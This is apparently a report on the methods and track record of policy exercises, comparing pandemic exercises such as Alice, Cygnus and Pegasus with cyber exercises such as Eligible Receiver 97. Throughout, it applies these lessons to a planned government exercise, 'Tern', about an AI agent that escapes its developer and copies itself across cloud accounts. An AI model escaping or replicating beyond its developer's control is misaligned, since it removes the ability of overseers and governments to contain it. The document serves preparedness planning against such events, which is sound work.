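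| Groups, all making the same decision | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |

Each group counts once, however many players it has, because its members heard the same arguments and made one decision together. Counting the 48 players in four groups of 12 as separate votes would raise the lower end to 93%, but this would overstate the precision of the result. This is why the 580 players in Schneider and colleagues' hacking experiment produced 115 team decisions to compare. The notes that players write before the discussion are closer to 48 separate opinions, although all the players have heard the same briefing.

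Inviting the same people repeatedly weakens the evidence further. Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined findings from many games and gave more weight to those that came up more often. These findings were mostly comments from senior experts, many of whom attended one game after another, so a person with a favourite idea could make it look like a repeated finding.

The calculation also assumes that every group plays the same scenario. If the organisers move the deadline after two runs, each version has only two groups, and the lower end for each version falls to 16%. If they change something before every run, it falls to 2.5%, and the 40% figure applies only to the average across the four versions. RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups played slightly different versions, so their agreement has the same weakness.

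Changes between groups can also make their results less independent. If the first group thinks of asking the company to copy the server, and the organisers add that idea to the next group's menu, the second group's agreement is partly due to the first group. Planned changes are more useful. If four groups keep the server despite different deadlines and suspects, the decision probably doesn't depend much on either, provided the organisers recorded what they changed.

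This arithmetic doesn't matter for a finding that needs only one example. If one justice minister names the wrong office, the government has a problem to fix, whether or not the next three ministers would have known the answer.

### Are games research data?

Researchers disagree about how far to take this concern with numbers. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, accept traditional games for teaching and exploration but think analysts draw conclusions from them that only an experiment could support. They would test such conclusions by running many games with and without a single change, as they did with SIGNAL, the online nuclear game. They also distrust control cells, whose rulings can push a game towards the result its sponsor wants. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, also want to bring social science methods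 into wargaming.

The game designer Ed McGrady sees this as a misunderstanding of what games are for. In *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, published by War on the Rocks, he describes most games as messy, unrepeatable events with "dirty" data and notes that often miss the best parts. He thinks games are valuable because they show how ambition, fear and misunderstanding affect decisions, and that they should produce ideas for analysts to test by other means. He points out that wars are also messy and unrepeatable, yet people still learn from them.

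That comparison works better for the players' reasoning than for the outcome. As Rubel explains, the result of a real battle can reflect causes that historians haven't identified. In a game, the unexplained part may be only a dice roll or an umpire's choice. If a copy of Tern escapes on Wednesday evening, the escape isn't evidence about real AI agents, but the ministers' arguments beforehand may be worth studying.

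Designers who control an exercise more tightly usually give up something else. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict between realism, players' engagement and usefulness for analysis, which includes being able to repeat a game and isolate causes. Giving players more options may make a game more realistic, but researchers then need more runs to find a pattern. The scripted opponent in Schneider and colleagues' experiment made the teams easy to compare, but the players never faced the consequences of their first decision. In Island Intercept, a game about a crisis over Taiwan, players face a live opponent and the results of their own moves, but they may act out caricatures of Washington and Beijing.

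Invented countries don't entirely solve that problem. While developing SIGNAL, Reddie and colleagues found that people played the large country at the top of the map as Russia, although nothing on the map identified it that way.

The experimenters don't always meet their own standards. A critique in War on the Rocks found that most games described as analytic had neither adequate measures of statistical significance nor enough control games. Goldblum and Reddie write that SIGNAL gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Their published study is more cautious. It reports that such weapons made escalation more likely in surveys, but that this trend diminished in the game.

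For Tern, the most useful approach is probably the one Banks suggests in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*. Banks, who directs a wargaming network at King's College London, says analysts can treat a game as a single case and explain in detail why it turned out as it did. They can also look for a mechanism that might operate elsewhere. The Tern organisers could then report that this committee set aside the server problem when the newspaper called, and that a press inquiry can displace a more urgent legal task. To say how often that happens, or how much time is lost, they would need the kind of experiment Goldblum and Reddie recommend.

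### The debrief and the report

Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* warns that the intellectual energy of a good game fades quickly, so the debrief should take place the same day. After the players hand in their final judgements, the facilitator opens the envelope and tells them which events really happened in 2026 and which the writers invented. The players then read out their objections to the scenario. Rubel notes that players sometimes attack a scenario to protect themselves against the possibility of losing, but an objection may also contain a fact the writers missed, so the organisers should check each one with a specialist before dismissing it.

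In the after-action report, readers should be able to trace every finding back to something a notetaker saw or heard. After four runs, one entry for Tern might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Ministers did not know who could legally ask a foreign cloud company to preserve a server |
| Observations | In three runs, ministers named different offices. In the fourth, nobody could name one |
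| Cause | Players, since no briefing or inject mentioned the subject |
| Assumption | The company would insist on a legal request. The writers invented the company, but a lawyer thought this realistic |
| Dissent | One player thought a call from the ambassador would be enough |
| Recommendation | Choose one office to make these requests, with a deputy and a telephone that somebody answers at night |
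| Owner | The justice ministry's head of international cooperation |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |

Smith and colleagues do some of this well. They usually report how many groups raised an issue, and they include the players' disagreement about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. But they address most of their proposals to the US government as a whole, without dates. RAND can't order an agency to act, but it could suggest which one should start. An auditor would then know whom to ask about a recommendation, though the agency might still not carry it out.

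Dissent matters most when it threatens the sponsor's plan. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff played through their attack. Historians have often criticised the umpires for bringing back a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game, but Rubel defends them because the dice had produced a very unlikely hit. He considers it more serious that the planners ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway, as they later did. The planners were relying on surprise and had no time to start again, so they didn't even order more searches in that area.

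Rubel recommends that the head of the sponsoring organisation get the results directly from the people who ran the game, before staff can soften them. For Tern, that means the minister should see the dissenting notes as well as the agreed recommendations, even if only one player asked the awkward question.

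## What pandemic exercises showed once a pandemic came

Governments and research centres had been rehearsing pandemics for nearly two decades when COVID-19 arrived. We can therefore compare what they assumed and recommended with what happened, which isn't yet possible for an exercise about an escaped AI agent. Six of the best-known exercises prepared for quite different diseases:

| Exercise | Players | Disease assumed | Main findings | What happened next |
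|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, US, June 2001 | Mostly former officials, playing the National Security Council | Smallpox, which attackers release in three states | The country had too little vaccine and too few spare hospital beds, and federal and state leaders disagreed | The government bought enough vaccine for everybody after the September 11 and anthrax attacks |
| Alice, UK, February 2016 | 32 people, mainly from national health bodies | MERS, a coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases | Officials needed plans for quarantine, protective equipment and sampling outside hospitals | Nobody assigned the 12 actions, and some remained unfinished |
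| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | More than 950 people from governments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons | Pandemic influenza, infecting up to half the population | The country could not cope with a severe pandemic | 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020 |
| Clade X, US, May 2018 | Serving and former politicians and officials, playing the president's advisers | An engineered virus with no vaccine | The country should be able to develop vaccines for new diseases within months | COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year, thanks largely to earlier research and emergency spending |
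| Crimson Contagion, US, January to August 2019 | Federal agencies, 12 states, local health departments and hospitals | Influenza from China, killing 586,000 Americans | Agencies disagreed about who was in charge, and lacked money and supplies | Officials finished the report in January 2020 |
| Event 201, US, October 2019 | 15 people from business, government and public health | A new coronavirus, killing 65 million people worldwide in 18 months | Governments and companies should cooperate on supplies, travel and misinformation | The organisers published their recommendations in January 2020 |

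Dark Winter seems to have had the clearest result, but the attacks later that year gave officials other reasons to buy vaccine. The exercise's writers also assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, which some epidemiologists thought far too many. The players lost control as quickly as they did partly because of that assumption.

### Influenza as the template

Britain's preparations are the easiest to follow, because a public inquiry had the legal power to demand documents and heard 68 witnesses on this subject. In the inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, the government's worst case was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 for other emerging infectious diseases. No scenario covered the range between those figures, and COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

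The scenarios also differed in what they assumed a government could do. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, so planners mostly asked how to care for enormous numbers of sick and dying people. The smaller scenario, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would control the disease. Planners therefore associated tracing with outbreaks of a few hundred cases and gave little thought to stopping a disease that could infect millions.

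Cygnus followed the influenza template closely. It simulated an H2N2 pandemic, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, and began in the pandemic's seventh week. By then players could discuss crowded hospitals and excess deaths, but not whether an early response might have kept the virus out or slowed it down.

A very small version of the grid used to find overlooked combinations for the Tern exercise would have helped here. If one side lists influenza and coronaviruses, and the other lists small outbreaks and pandemics, Cygnus covers pandemic influenza and Alice covers a small coronavirus outbreak, but the box for a coronavirus pandemic stays empty. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the UK's four nations had tested a new disease on that scale, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Nobody at the health department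 or Public Health England had considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how to stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

Officials concentrated on influenza partly because experts across the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic risk, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies office, told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, said that no amount of planning can prevent surprises.

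These points are fair in general, but they don't explain this gap very well. SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could spread between people, and in 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its priority list to represent an unknown germ. The planners didn't have to imagine anything very strange, since they could have raised the number of cases in the Alice scenario from 50 to 50,000.

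### What Alice's players asked for

Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a tabletop exercise that Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, commissioned after an outbreak of MERS in South Korea. It ran from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. In the scenario, 60 people returned from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, and ten days later three of them went to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts.

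The players argued most about whether to restrict people's movements. Some thought of self-isolation as voluntary and quarantine as compulsory, but others used the words interchangeably. They considered holding people in hotels, as South Korea had done, and wondered whether the law would allow it. They asked who would look after people stuck at home, and what to do with a contact who felt well but needed dialysis. They couldn't settle these questions in a day, so they asked for a plan comparing the options.

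On contact tracing, they asked for a live database, possibly online, and a better definition of a close contact. The existing definition required more than 15 minutes face to face, in a closed setting, with a confirmed patient who had symptoms. They also found that there was no systematic way to take samples from people outside hospital, and that no profession was clearly responsible for deciding whether a contact could safely stay at home.

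The players also wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, roughly 26 times the number of contacts in their scenario. They had started to ask about a bigger outbreak than the one in the exercise. One of their 12 actions was a briefing paper on the Korean response.

The list of actions in Public Health England's report on Exercise Alice has a column for assigning each one, but that column is empty. Christopher Wormald, who became the health department's top official three months after the exercise, told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of the actions. It completed neither the Korean briefing paper nor the quarantine plan. England began to quarantine some travellers in hotels on 15 February 2021, exactly five years after the exercise's players had discussed using hotels.

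Loss of institutional memory can't be the whole explanation, because Chris Whitty, chief medical officer during the pandemic, is listed as a participant. But few other people knew about Alice. According to the government's records, ministers first received a copy of the report in December 2020, after a freedom of information request. The association that represents English councils learned of the exercise from the inquiry in 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

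All 21 players who returned a feedback form agreed that Alice had achieved its aim and identified important areas for development, but positive feedback is a poor guide to what an organisation will do.

An official could have fully completed Alice's testing action and still had far too few laboratories in 2020. The action was to develop and expand a serology assay, a blood test for antibodies, not the swab tests that people later queued for. Ben Dyson, giving evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), accepted that expanding testing capacity was one of Alice's lessons but did not think the report envisaged the "industrial-scale" testing of 2020. Public Health England's former chief executive also told the inquiry that, for dangerous new diseases, "large scale" meant a few hundred cases.

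According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) found that the country quickly developed a reliable test in January 2020, but had stopped widespread community testing by March because it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity.

### How the work after Cygnus stalled

Cygnus got much more attention than Alice. According to the *Exercise Cygnus Report*, Britain's emergency command structures were a sound basis for responding to pandemic influenza, but its plans, policies and capability were not enough for a severe pandemic.

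When ministers discussed Exercise Cygnus in February 2017, they went beyond its scenario. They agreed that the government should consider asking people outside essential services to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Doing all three would have filled much of the gap Cygnus left. But the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up the next month to continue the work, included none of them in its work plan.

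The board had a list of tasks, a deadline of early 2018 and two departments in charge. By August 2017, Hammond was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. From late 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took up more and more staff time. The board did not meet for a year, and the ministers' committee that had created it never met after February 2017. The Welsh board seems to have waited for the UK board to update the 2011 national influenza strategy before doing its own work, but the update never came.

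Brexit preparations explain some of the delay, but not Hammond's warning in 2017 or the missed deadline. Two former ministers argued that these preparations also helped, because the government learned more about medical supply chains and hired about 15,000 people it could later move to the pandemic response. They may well be right, but this was luck, since nobody had hired those people for a pandemic.

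The board's existence may even have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had been reassured to learn that a structure with resources was in place to deal with Cygnus's findings. A minister told that nobody was doing the work might have asked more questions.

### Three different failures

People often say that governments ignored their pandemic exercises, but this combines three failures. An exercise can have the wrong scenario, so that players never face the problem that later matters. It can produce the right finding, which officials then ignore by giving nobody the job of acting on it. Or officials can agree on the right plan but fail to fund or follow it. One exercise can suffer from all three:

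| Exercise | What was missing in 2020 | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | Preparation for a disease with no vaccine | Wrong scenario | A smallpox vaccine existed, so players only had to worry about the number of doses |
| Alice | Mass testing and contact tracing | Wrong scenario | The outbreak stopped at 50 confirmed cases |
| Alice | A plan for quarantine | Right finding ignored | Players asked for one, but nobody received the task |
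| Cygnus | Practice at stopping an outbreak early | Wrong scenario | Play began in the seventh week |
| Cygnus | Enough capacity in social care | Right plan not funded or followed | The board had the task and a deadline, but had not finished |
| Clade X | Enough public health staff to trace contacts | Undetermined | Players wanted a stronger public health system, but a shortage two years later doesn't show why nobody had fixed it |
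| Crimson Contagion | Enough masks | Right plan not funded or followed | The US had not replaced most of the masks it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic |

Crimson Contagion's organisers could hardly have prevented the mask shortage, because they finished their report the same month the first American fell ill. The country had known for a decade that its stockpile was depleted. The organisers deserve credit for noticing the problem again, but the people who set the budgets were responsible for the earlier failure to buy masks.

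Event 201 doesn't fit into the table, because its scenario was good and its recommendations came too soon before the pandemic to have been ignored for long. Its writers chose a coronavirus that people with mild symptoms could spread. But one recommendation was to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, whereas Taiwan restricted international travel early, quickly traced possible contacts, and limited the spread. Hallett heard evidence that early border restrictions, together with testing, tracing and quarantine, might contain such a virus until a vaccine arrived. It is still uncertain whether other countries could have copied Taiwan. But a realistic scenario doesn't guarantee good advice, especially if the players and organisers share a belief that the exercise doesn't test.

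Each of these failures needs a different remedy. More scenarios might have revealed how many laboratories a pandemic required, but they would not have produced Alice's quarantine plan, which somebody had to be appointed to write. Cygnus had examined social care and the board had accepted it as its job, but ministers still needed to protect the staff and money for it. Officials who treat all three as a failure to learn lessons may respond by holding another exercise, which is the cheapest remedy but often the wrong one.

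### What the exercises got right

Several warnings were accurate. Crimson Contagion's players argued about which federal agency was in charge, struggled to get protective equipment to the states and disagreed about closing schools. All three problems recurred within months. Cygnus's players asked how much support social care would need if hospitals moved patients out to free beds. In March 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes. The players had foreseen the pressure on those homes, although the lesson was about capacity, not about patients bringing the virus with them.

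Some of the follow-up work was useful too. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill for pandemic influenza, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The draft could be reused for a coronavirus because the legal powers a government needs do not depend much on which respiratory virus it faces.

But planners can easily get too much credit for general warnings. Shipshape, a British exercise about SARS held in June 2003, had already identified contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes as important, but most of these would matter in any serious respiratory pandemic. The question about discharging patients from hospital is more impressive because it concerned a specific decision and the people who would have to deal with its effects.

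South Korea has the best-known example of a useful drill. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen of its disease experts took part in an exercise in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to identify the germ and test for it, which officials later said helped them when the real virus arrived within weeks. The exercise focused on a narrow technical question, and the participants were the people who would have to answer it in a real outbreak.

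Even so, we can't tell how much the drill contributed. After the 2015 outbreak, in which 186 people caught MERS, South Korea added hospital and isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Hallett attributes South Korea's early success to these systems, and Taiwan's ability to expand testing to its experience of SARS. Hallett gives exercises little credit in either case. The drill may have worked so well because the laboratories already existed. The MERS outbreak may also explain why officials took the drill seriously.

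Comparing these countries with Britain doesn't separate the effect of exercises from that of experience. Britain held many exercises but had only one confirmed SARS case, which might suggest that experience matters more. But the countries also differed in their laws, politics, geography and funding for exercises. To separate the effects, we would need similar countries with the same experience but different exercises, and there aren't enough of them.

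Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. South Korean officials remembered an outbreak that had frightened them, but Britain's most recent pandemic before Cygnus, the 2009 swine flu, had gone fairly well. It was mild for most people and left many stockpiles untouched. Cygnus's organisers found that players relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

### How people misread Event 201

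The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. They broadcast it online, with invented news reports about the fictional disease. When a real coronavirus began to spread about two months later, people shared the recordings as proof that the organisers had known about the pandemic or planned it. A conspiracy film made the same accusation in August 2020.

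The Johns Hopkins centre responded on 24 January 2020 that the exercise was not a prediction and that the data in its model did not resemble the new virus. This was correct, but it could not persuade many of the people who already suspected the organisers. The resemblance looked too close to be a coincidence, particularly to people who had never heard of other pandemic exercises.

Such coincidences are to be expected. Coronaviruses had caused two alarming outbreaks since 2002, and WHO's list of priority diseases included both diseases. Suppose organisers hold five pandemic exercises in the six months before an outbreak, and each has a 25% chance of using a coronavirus. The chance that at least one does is about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). If a coronavirus pandemic follows, people will notice any exercise that used a coronavirus and forget those about influenza or smallpox.

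AI exercises could easily have the same problem. The Tern writers have a newspaper report that a Larkfield AI has escaped. If they make a realistic video of the report, and a real developer loses an agent in March 2027, somebody will probably post the video without the opening title that explains it is fictional. The writers should therefore put the word "fictional" on every page and throughout every video. Larkfield's invented name also helps, since nobody can mistake the material for a real company's private warning.

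Publishing the assumption register at the time of the exercise would show which public evidence led to each choice. Publishing the other scenarios in the series, including the dull ones and the false alarm, would make a later match between one scenario and a real event look less uncanny. The writers can withhold details that would help an attacker.

Keeping the whole exercise secret would be a mistake. People still became suspicious when they eventually heard about Exercise Alice, and the secrecy meant that useful questions were withheld from the councils that would have had to help with quarantine. Hallett recommends publishing a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, a plan naming who will do what, unless national security prevents it.

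### Exercise Pegasus

Nearly nine years after Cygnus, the UK held a much larger pandemic exercise, Pegasus. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, which covered the emergence of a disease and attempts to contain it and limit the damage. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, so players could not simply rely on their experience of influenza or COVID-19.

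Pegasus reflects several of Hallett's criticisms. It began with the disease's emergence, which gave players a chance to contain it. Every government department and all the devolved governments took part, along with the local partnerships that plan for emergencies. Only eight of 42 such partnerships had joined Cygnus. For Pegasus, 17 partnerships took part in a preparatory tabletop, Exercise Solaris, and the organisers planned to use their feedback to help design the scenario, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. The partnerships complained about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources before the main exercise began.

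Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* reproduces a debate in which a minister, Baroness Anderson, said that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals. The organisers also held 16 focus groups and four population surveys, which together reached 2,000 members of the public. Asking the public is a good way to find out whether people would follow an instruction to stay at home, and why they might not, because ministers playing the government can only guess.

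One member of the House of Lords objected that a real pandemic exhausts people, which Pegasus couldn't reproduce in three separate days with weeks of rest between them. Baroness Anderson replied that exercises also ensure that the right people know each other and that processes are in place, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. Another member reported that local partnerships were clearer about their roles but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. If so, part of Pegasus's benefit could be lost before the next pandemic for lack of funding, which also held up the work after Cygnus.

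The government has published little about what Pegasus found. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, draws on early findings from the exercise and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. It includes plans to expand testing to the whole population, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*. The government intends to complete the strategy's improvements in England by 2030. Since the strategy also draws on the pandemic and the inquiry, we can't tell which improvements needed an exercise, though mass testing hardly did.

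According to Hansard (2026), Baroness Anderson promised in January the full report for this winter. If Hallett's three-month limit ran from the end of live participation on 5 November, the report was due by early February 2026. The government may instead be counting from a fourth phase, on recovery, which it planned for summer 2026. Either way, a local official who wanted to correct a mistake from September 2025 has had to wait more than a year for the official findings.

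### What designers can take from this, and what they can't

An organisation that has run several exercises should review them together. A government might have rehearsed one escaped agent at a single cloud company in one exercise and a cyberattack on the whole country in another, but never an agent spreading through networks nationwide. Designers can list the causes and sizes of the incidents they have rehearsed, then run one of the missing combinations. They should ask players which countermeasures would still work with 650,000 contacts instead of 650, or 3,000 copies of Tern instead of three.

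The starting point is also worth changing. The Tern exercise starts 20 days after the suspicious data left Larkfield's network, so ministers can't practise preventing an escape. That is acceptable for one exercise about the first three days of a government response, but if every exercise in the series starts after the escape, officials may come to assume, as influenza planners did, that nobody can do much beforehand. Another version could start with an odd alert at Larkfield during the test and have players work out who has the authority to stop the test.

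After the exercise, somebody should check the work plan against everything that players and ministers asked for, because the readiness board's list looked thorough but left out the three most important items. A separate progress check should report staff and money as well as the number of meetings. The board's existence would have reassured Hancock much less if he had seen that it was short of people and years behind.

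All these lessons come from a single pandemic, and we know which assumptions to criticise because we know what happened. COVID-19 was also less novel than an escaped AI agent would be. Doctors had seen four influenza pandemics since 1918 and two dangerous coronaviruses since 2002. Exercise writers knew that a respiratory virus needs people to carry it, that symptoms appear some time after infection, and that keeping people apart slows the spread, so they could get many details wrong and still prepare people usefully. The Tern writers have no comparable knowledge of how copies of an AI would spread, so the accurate warnings from pandemic exercises should reassure them less than they might seem to.

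The failures to act on an exercise's lessons probably carry over better to AI, because they depended on how government offices work and not on the virus. If the 2020 pandemic had been influenza, Cygnus would have looked like an excellent choice of scenario, but most of its lessons would still not have been fully acted on.

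## What cyber exercises achieved before and after real attacks

Pandemic planners had several real outbreaks to learn from, but in early 1995 nobody had used a computer to black out a city or paralyse a country's banks. The US defence department expected somebody eventually would, and asked RAND what the government should do about it. RAND responded with The Day After in Cyberspace, an exercise that was the forerunner of RAND's AI exercises. Three decades of real attacks make it possible to check the exercise's assumptions.

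### The Day After in Cyberspace

*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a half-day exercise in which groups of eight to ten people acted as advisers to the US president. In each of three steps, a group revised a draft memo on the president's options. The first two steps dealt with the start of a crisis and its aftermath, and the third was the backcasting that RAND now includes in some of its AI exercises. More than 170 people from government, the armed forces, industry and research took part between February and June 1995, and RAND revised the scenario as it went along.

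The writers considered four settings, including a Chinese move against Taiwan and a revolution in Mexico. They chose an Iranian threat to Saudi Arabia, partly because senior players already knew the region and would find the story credible. A familiar setting is a sensible way to introduce a new kind of attack, because players don't have to learn an unfamiliar political crisis at the same time.

The scenario is set in May 2000, as the United States prepares to send troops to the Persian Gulf. Telephones fail in northern California and Oregon. A control fault causes an explosion at a Saudi refinery, and a high-speed train in Maryland hits a misrouted freight train, killing more than 60 people. The director of central intelligence can't say whether Iran is testing its abilities, beginning a campaign or has already done most of what it can. American opponents of the war may also be responsible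 for some of the attacks. In the second step, bad data ruins the military's deployment plan, and an airliner crashes near Chicago after its flight software fails.

Molander and colleagues admit to "purposely bringing together in one concentrated period" the high-end versions of the threats they had found. They also decided in advance what the president would do after the first step, so players read the same second briefing regardless of what they had recommended. But they never revealed who was behind the attacks, which gave players more to argue about than in RAND's later rogue-agent scenario.

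Players widely agreed that someone in the president's office should take charge of the problem, but disagreed on who. In the June session, one team wanted a new official reporting to the vice president, another chose the budget office, and a third wanted to combine the national security and economic councils. Their disagreement is good evidence of a real gap, because the players knew these offices from their work.

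Another recommendation, to study a "minimum essential information infrastructure", owed more to the exercise's writers. This was a protected core of systems that would keep the country running during an attack. In the scenario they gave players, the government had already set one up in 1999. One team thought the idea neither feasible nor affordable, but RAND still recommended studying it. The remaining recommendations were to assess the country's weaknesses, decide how far the government should help private companies, and revise military strategy to allow for attacks at home.

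In most groups, players became more worried as the exercise went on. Molander and colleagues had the same experience and thought it came from learning more. They may be right, but people also tend to find an event more likely after imagining it. RAND had no comparison group that learned the same facts without the story. RAND's shorter account, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), still called the problem largely hypothetical. RAND's *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA* (1996) describes a second exercise, held in March 1996, in which about 60 people suggested research that could make American networks safer.

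Several of the imagined attacks have since had real counterparts:

| In the scenario | Later attack | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A control fault blows up part of a Saudi Aramco refinery | In 2012, malware wiped tens of thousands of the company's computers, and US officials suspected Iran | The malware hit office computers, and oil production continued |
| Most of Cairo loses power, perhaps through sabotage | In 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine | Engineers restored power within hours, partly by working the breakers by hand |
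| Thieves take nearly $1.2 billion from a Saudi bank | In 2016, hackers tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank | Banks stopped most of the transfers, but the thieves got about $81 million |
| Somebody at a supplier tampers with an airliner's software | In 2020, investigators found that Russian spies had tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds | The spies wanted information, not a crash |
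| CNN's signal cuts out for several minutes | In 2015, hackers took the French network TV5Monde off the air | They posed as Islamists, but investigators later suspected Russians |

The scenario contained more than a dozen attacks, so some were bound to resemble later events. Even so, the writers predicted the targets and methods well, probably because they extrapolated from documented weaknesses. Their reading list included official studies of network security and Clifford Stoll's account of tracing a hacker who had broken into American military computers.

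They did much worse with scale and speed. The real attacks in the table took place over eight years and caused no known deaths, whereas the scenario packed most of its attacks into less than three weeks. The Tern writers should expect their story to have similar strengths and weaknesses. They have good evidence that an agent can get into a cloud customer's account, but very little about how many accounts it could enter in a week.

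### Eligible Receiver 97

RAND's players could discuss what to do if hackers broke into military networks, but they couldn't find out whether hackers would succeed. In June 1997, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff tested this directly in an exercise. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses declassified records to describe how a National Security Agency team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team used ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet.

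The hackers showed they could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. They actually broke into defence department networks, and got far enough to seriously weaken commanders' control of their forces. Role-players also hijacked a real ship, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking stations. Keith Abernethy, who chose the hackers' targets, said the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his team had used only about 30% of what it had ready.

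The writers had invented the alliance between the three countries, but they didn't have to decide whether the break-in would work, so nobody could dismiss the result as an umpire's generosity. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be to release a test agent inside a sealed copy of its own network, without telling the staff on duty, and time how long they take to notice and stop it. Ministers would learn more from that measurement than from an hour's discussion of how quickly the developer might respond.

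A Marine Corps general who observed the exercise reported that defenders found it hard to tell a crime from an attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. RAND's players had run into the same problem two years earlier. The general also noted that the exercise's design had limited military planners' role, so the organisers still had influence even though the hacking was live.

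In December 1998, the defence department created the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which later became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver led directly to it. But the task force was created 18 months after that exercise, and two real cases had alarmed the department in between. In February 1998, hackers entered unclassified military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the investigation, called Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them. Later that year, officials were investigating Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts of military data that they traced to Russia.

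Perhaps these intrusions were decisive and the exercise mattered little. The department didn't set up a task force in the eight months between Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise. Officials who doubted an exercise would also find it harder to ignore real hackers. But Solar Sunrise did little damage, and some officials might have treated it as a teenage prank if they hadn't already seen what a skilled team could do. Martelle also credits the exercise with speeding up plans for a system of alert levels for computer networks.

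Most likely, the department learned from Eligible Receiver what it lacked, then acted because of the intrusions. Martelle cites both the exercise and Solar Sunrise as evidence that the existing response office couldn't manage a fast-moving crisis. A dated proposal for the task force would help settle this. If officials drafted one before February 1998, the exercise deserves much more of the credit.

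It is also reasonable to treat the participants' accounts with some caution. Michael Sare, who led the hacking team, requested many of the records himself, and he, Abernethy and the task force's first commander have campaigned for their release. They know the exercise better than almost anyone, but they have an obvious reason to think it was important.

### Exercises that return every year or two

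Governments and industry bodies now repeat large cyber exercises, which test quite different things:

| Exercise | Organiser | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm, since 2006 | The US Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Whether agencies, states and companies can coordinate during a simulated national attack |
| GridEx, since 2011 | NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid | Whether utilities can keep power on, or restore it, after cyber and physical attacks |
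| Cyber Europe, since 2010 | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Whether countries and companies can manage an incident that crosses borders |
| Locked Shields, since 2010 | A NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia | Whether national teams can protect working computer systems against live attacks |

Locked Shields resembles Eligible Receiver because a red cell actually attacks the systems, although the organisers build them for the exercise. The other three mostly test how people communicate and make decisions, and their findings can be very similar from year to year. In the first Cyber Storm, players could deal with single incidents but had trouble recognising that several belonged to the same campaign. After the first Cyber Europe, many countries doubted that they could quickly find the right person to call in another country, even with a directory. GridEx has repeatedly led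 to calls for ways to communicate when ordinary telephones and the internet fail.

A finding may recur across exercises because nobody fixed the problem, but also because staff change jobs between exercises and organisers make the scenario harder each time. If the scenario's writers cut off the telephones, players will always report that they need better ones. Organisers could learn more by keeping one inject the same in every exercise, such as a 3 am call from an unfamiliar foreign agency, and recording how long players take to reach the right person.

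Real attacks have shown that these dull problems matter. When the WannaCry malware locked computers across England's health service in May 2017, the health department had a response plan, but nobody had tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Hospitals reported the attack to different organisations. Many had lost their email or switched it off, so staff used personal phones and WhatsApp. An exercise would probably have revealed the email problem in its first hour. It is less certain that anyone would have fixed it, given what happened to the actions from Exercise Alice.

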